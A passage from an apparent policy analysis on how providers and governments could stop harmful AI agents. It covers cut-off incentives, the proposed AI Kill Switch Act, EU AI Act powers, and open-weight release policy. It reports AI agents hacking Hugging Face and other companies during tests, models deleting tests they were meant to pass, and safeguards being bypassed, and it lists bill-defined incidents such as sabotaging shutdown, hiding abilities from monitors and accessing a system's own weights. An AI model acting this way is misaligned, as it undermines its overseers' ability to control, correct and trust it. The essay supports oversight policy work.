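Much of the harm from withdrawing a model would fall on harmless customers. If one in 10,000 agents on a model belongs to the fraud and the provider can't tell which, withdrawing the model stops 9,999 harmless agents for each harmful one. Some of those may do work that people can't quickly take over, such as sorting emergency calls. A model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw than Fable 5 was after three days. Its provider would probably want to be more certain first,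 which would take time.

According to Commey, a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to make sure that vendors can't disable critical government systems on their own. That is sensible for each agency, but it also means that a provider acting alone couldn't stop an agent in those systems by cutting off its access to a model.

### Orders and agreements

A government can change these choices by fining a provider that ignores an order to act. In the fraud without fallbacks, waiting is better by 1, so any fine above 1 is enough. With fallbacks, a provider that expects its competitor to wait would lose 3 by acting, so only a fine above 3 makes it act regardless of what it expects. A smaller fine still helps. With a fine of 2, a provider acts if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to act, instead of 75%. Paying the same amount toward the provider's costs would have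 the same effect as the fine, and would seem fairer when the provider has done nothing wrong.

An advance agreement without penalties works only in the case with fallbacks. Once both companies expect the other to keep the promise, keeping it is also the more profitable choice. Without fallbacks, each company still gains by breaking the promise and letting the other act alone. The agreement then needs a penalty, or some way for each company to check that the other has acted. (Competitors that jointly refuse a customer may also run into competition law, so they would probably want a government's approval.)

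The June suspension is one case in which an order changed a provider's decision. Anthropic shut down its models only after hours of argument and a legally binding letter. Rules agreed beforehand might have shortened the argument.

An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). This voluntary testing could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the order doesn't commit anyone to stop an agent that is already running.

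### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would legally require an off-switch, which is now a by-product of hosting. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to any company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

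Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

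The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
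- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario and gives examples, such as a system getting access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order a response proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to comply, preserve the weights and records, and notify users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as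 a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. The larger fine is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in July, so a company ordered to halt everything might lose less money by disobeying. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

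The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

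In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a related bill requiring developers to install a shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so this isn't a good measure of the Senate's opinion.

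### Would it have worked in 2026?

The bill's sponsors say it is meant to address the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Read literally, the bill might not have allowed an emergency order in either case.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation". The internal research model that drove most of the attack had never been on sale, so it wouldn't count as a system that OpenAI offered to others.

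A government lawyer could reply that an agent attacking another company over the public internet is no longer in a controlled environment. That seems a reasonable reading of "red-teaming", but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test qualified. The same question could arise in other cases, because by August Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during security tests. Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to what happens inside the test environment.

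Even with that change, an order would have come too late, because OpenAI didn't learn that the agents were its own until after Hugging Face had removed them. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Requiring companies to keep a tested way of stopping inference might have helped with the clean-up, which took OpenAI more than a week.

Researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which isn't one of the four kinds of incident. If the $500 million in revenue has to come from the particular model, Fable 5 would also be exempt in 2026, because it came out that June and earned nothing in 2025. Any new model would be exempt until at least the year after its release. The department could avoid this by counting a company's revenue from all its large models, and its power to revise the definitions probably allows that.

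The bill is better suited to a model that misbehaves than to an agent that can change models. An order goes to "the covered entity at issue", so if an agent switched from Claude to GPT, the government would probably have to make a new determination about OpenAI. The bill also doesn't clearly cover crime. If a thief uses an agent to rob a bank, the agent is doing what its operator intended but not what the model's developer intended, and it is unclear whose intention counts. Companies would have to be able to suspend the thief's account, but the government might not be able to order the suspension under the emergency power.

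Open-weight models are the largest gap. Lieu has said the bill as written wouldn't affect them, because people who download a model "can change whatever it is they want". The yearly revision of the definitions depends partly on how a developer makes its weights available, so a later rule might cover a company such as Moonshot. But the rule could only make Moonshot itself stop serving the model.

Bill Gates objects to the whole approach. According to Giella, he thinks that today's systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face case partly supports Gates, because OpenAI didn't know for nine days whose agents they were. Another bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses that problem more directly. It would have the government's standards institute develop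 ways to identify agents, verify who built and operates them, and revoke their access. However, better monitoring wouldn't make an unwilling provider act, so the two approaches aren't really alternatives to each other.

### What the European Commission can already do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers apply wherever the provider is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

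| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Grounds for the strongest measures | An incident has occurred | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| Strongest measure | Full shutdown | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Likely first step | Emergency order | Talks with the provider |
| Largest fine | $20 million a day | 3% of global annual turnover |

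The Commission can act before a model has caused harm. Its fines are also harder to ignore. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be nearly $2 billion. The American fine would take more than three months to reach that amount.

But these powers are designed for supervision, not emergencies. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the procedure to EU competition law, in which a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could be a good way to get providers to prepare for a cut-off, for example by promising to test their shutdown procedures, but it is poorly suited to stopping an agent that may finish its attack overnight.

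The measures also apply to whole models, so they don't help much with a single harmful agent. Withdrawing a model from the European market would stop lawful European customers from using it, but an agent run from elsewhere could keep using it.

### Protecting the off-switch by limiting open weights

If publishing a model's weights puts it beyond any provider's control, one way to keep the off-switch is to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. The main argument for this is that a release can't be undone. A government that wrongly blocks a release can allow it the next year, but it can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be good at helping people attack hospitals. Waiting until a model's dangers are well understood therefore has some value, even if most releases would be harmless.

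A limit could apply only to models above some level of dangerous ability, delay publication for a fixed period, or require developers to weaken particular abilities first, as Moonshot did voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Small models that sort email or summarise articles could stay freely available under any of these options.

US officials debated a different kind of limit in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials had considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright, including regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Stan (2026) reports in *White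 House* that a White House official then accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips and copying from American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, during this debate. Developers everywhere, including in the United States, could then copy and modify the model, and Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted their computing systems to run it, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). American controls on Nvidia chips therefore can't determine who runs it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the alleged copying. The government was relying instead on restrictions on government purchasing, technical defences against copying, and support for American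 open-weight models.

A ban on using Chinese models would affect the wrong people if the aim is to stop criminals. Law-abiding companies would delete their copies of Kimi and go back to hosted American models, where a provider could cut them off, while criminals would keep their copies. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, considers an outright ban on downloadable models nearly impossible to enforce. The ban might still help against a harmful instruction that spreads through ordinary companies' agents, because more of those agents would depend on a provider, but that seems a small gain for such a broad restriction.

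### One country's restraint

A limit on publication works better than a ban on use because it applies before any copies exist. But the United States can impose it only on its own developers. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could keep publishing. A commentary, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), argues that American restrictions wouldn't reduce the cybersecurity threat, since everyone else could still get the models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say restrictions wouldn't halt China's progress. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but the best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese.

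American limits alone would mostly remove models like Amazon's Ergo, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's measure. Criminals would lose almost nothing, and companies that want an open-weight model would have more reason to choose a Chinese one. Limits would make a real difference only if China took part. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, but as Commey points out, those rules give it no power to recall copies held abroad. Its official policy is also to promote open-source models internationally.

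Limits on open-weight models would also benefit the companies that sell hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with open-weight models that cost far less, so their arguments for restricting such models deserve some suspicion. Commey notes that developers may also have self-interested reasons to publish weights, such as weakening a competitor or establishing a standard, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

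### Who controls the switch

If there were fewer open-weight models, a handful of companies could stop more agents, and so could any government able to give those companies orders. People who worry about that power can cite recent examples.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that critics fear a shutdown power could become a political weapon. The administration that would hold that power had already barred Anthropic from federal use and called the company "radical left" after it refused to let Claude be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

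The AI Kill Switch Act has some protections against abuse. A shutdown order has to be proportionate, Congress gets a report, and a court can review the decision. But the officials the Secretary consults don't have to agree, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. AI models often do small things nobody intended, such as deleting a test they were supposed to pass. A hostile official could call that pursuing an unintended goal and order a shutdown, which could stay in force for up to a week before the company's first appeal was decided.

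Customers abroad have the added problem of depending on a government they can't vote out. The June order specifically targeted foreign nationals. A day before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down foreign fears of a "kill switch" in American AI, according to The Next Web. A European hospital that trusts Anthropic may still want a model that the US government can't switch off.

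Defenders against cyberattacks also need models they control, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. This is a strong argument for local access but a weaker one for publishing weights to everyone. Commey suggests that an organisation could instead keep a vetted private copy of a model, which the developer need not publish, or that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with an isolated workspace and records that nobody can secretly alter. Either could work for a large hospital group or a national response team, but would probably be less useful to a volunteer who maintains widely used free software and isn't on any list of recognised responders.

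### Who does withholding delay?

Commey's paper gives the dispute over defenders a mathematical form. A developer has a model that can help both attackers and defenders, and a planner chooses among four policies:

- keep it hosted
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
- publish the weights with safeguards
- publish them with hardly any restrictions

The planner wants to maximise the benefits to society minus the harm, with later effects counting for less than earlier ones.

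If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised gangs, can look for a substitute. They might steal one, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign release. Defenders can look for substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers have few other options and mostly use whatever is freely available.

Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 13 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so after *t* years a group's expected ability is *q*e^(−*λt*) higher than it would otherwise have been, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With *q* = 1 for every group, the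 figures after one year are as follows.

| Group | Would have a substitute anyway | Ability added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 1 |

The paper's main result is that withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers a head start if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In that case, publishing the model adds more to defenders' ability than to theirs. But publication adds the most to the ability of opportunistic attackers, whom a provider can stop most easily because they have no substitute. The case for publication therefore depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do, which the formula can't determine.

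Giving the model to selected defenders first helps only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's example, defenders take about five months on average to install it. A one-year head start then has about a 70% chance of working, and a four-month one about 50%. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working.

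With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it after about 21 months. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, followed by keeping the model hosted. Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, defenders first in 31%, hosting in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. With a narrower range of values, hosting was best in 8% of cases, and with a wider range in 32%. Hosting was best much more often when opportunistic misuse was high, in 38% of cases in the highest quarter of the range for misuse compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

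Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured the model's main inputs, including how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute. The assumption that the two searches are independent looks especially doubtful, because in 2026 both groups could get a substitute at the same moment, when a Chinese lab published its weights. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding an American model delays both groups about equally, and the attackers' head start largely disappears. Attackers would keep some advantage through theft and illegal resale, which honest defenders can't use.

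The model also assumes that a published AI model is useful immediately. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a system with at least 64 accelerators, which a criminal gang may be able to afford more easily than a small hospital can. Commey tests such delays separately and finds that publishing immediately with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the published model sooner than attackers do.

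A bigger omission, for the question of stopping agents, is that the model never represents a cut-off. The benefits of being able to withdraw a hosted model enter only indirectly, through two inputs, a low level of misuse for hosted models and an extra cost for publishing weights. The model also covers only people who misuse AI, not agents that act against their operators' wishes. A planner who worries mostly about such agents would have to set the publication cost much higher, and Commey's results don't show how high it should be.

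### Does using the off-switch wear it out?

Some critics argue that each cut-off makes users less willing to depend on a provider, which makes later cut-offs less effective. Blockchain Commons, which promotes technology that its users control themselves, responded to the June suspension with an article urging people to own their models and hardware. The argument makes sense, since an operator who has lost access once has a good reason to prepare for another cut-off. But the article is advocacy and gives no figures on how many people followed its advice.

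The evidence is weak. OpenRouter's traffic in June doesn't show that the suspension drove many customers away from Anthropic. The April change for OpenClaw users probably did drive some of them to other models, but mainly by raising the price.

Price also explains much of the wider move to open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that companies were already leaving expensive models for cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared, and quotes one executive who says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Most of these companies rent the models from a host, which can still cut off their access.

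Whether using cut-offs sparingly would help depends on why operators move to local models. If each big cut-off permanently drove 5% of the remaining operators to local models, ten cut-offs would leave 60% on hosted models, and governments would have good reason to save cut-offs for real emergencies. But if 5% left every month because local models were cheaper, holding back would achieve little, since only 54% would remain after a year without any cut-offs.

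The effect probably also depends on the kind of cut-off. Closing a fraudster's account is unlikely to worry an honest company, which may never hear about it. Withdrawing a popular model from everyone overnight, without a clear explanation, gives every customer a reason to make other plans. Clear rules, a working appeals process and a backup model for important services would reduce that reaction, but the harmful agent must not be able to use the backup too.

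A provider could measure the effect by checking whether customers who lost access to a model bought fewer calls over the following year than similar customers who kept it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would miss companies that had bought hardware as a reserve but were still paying for Claude.
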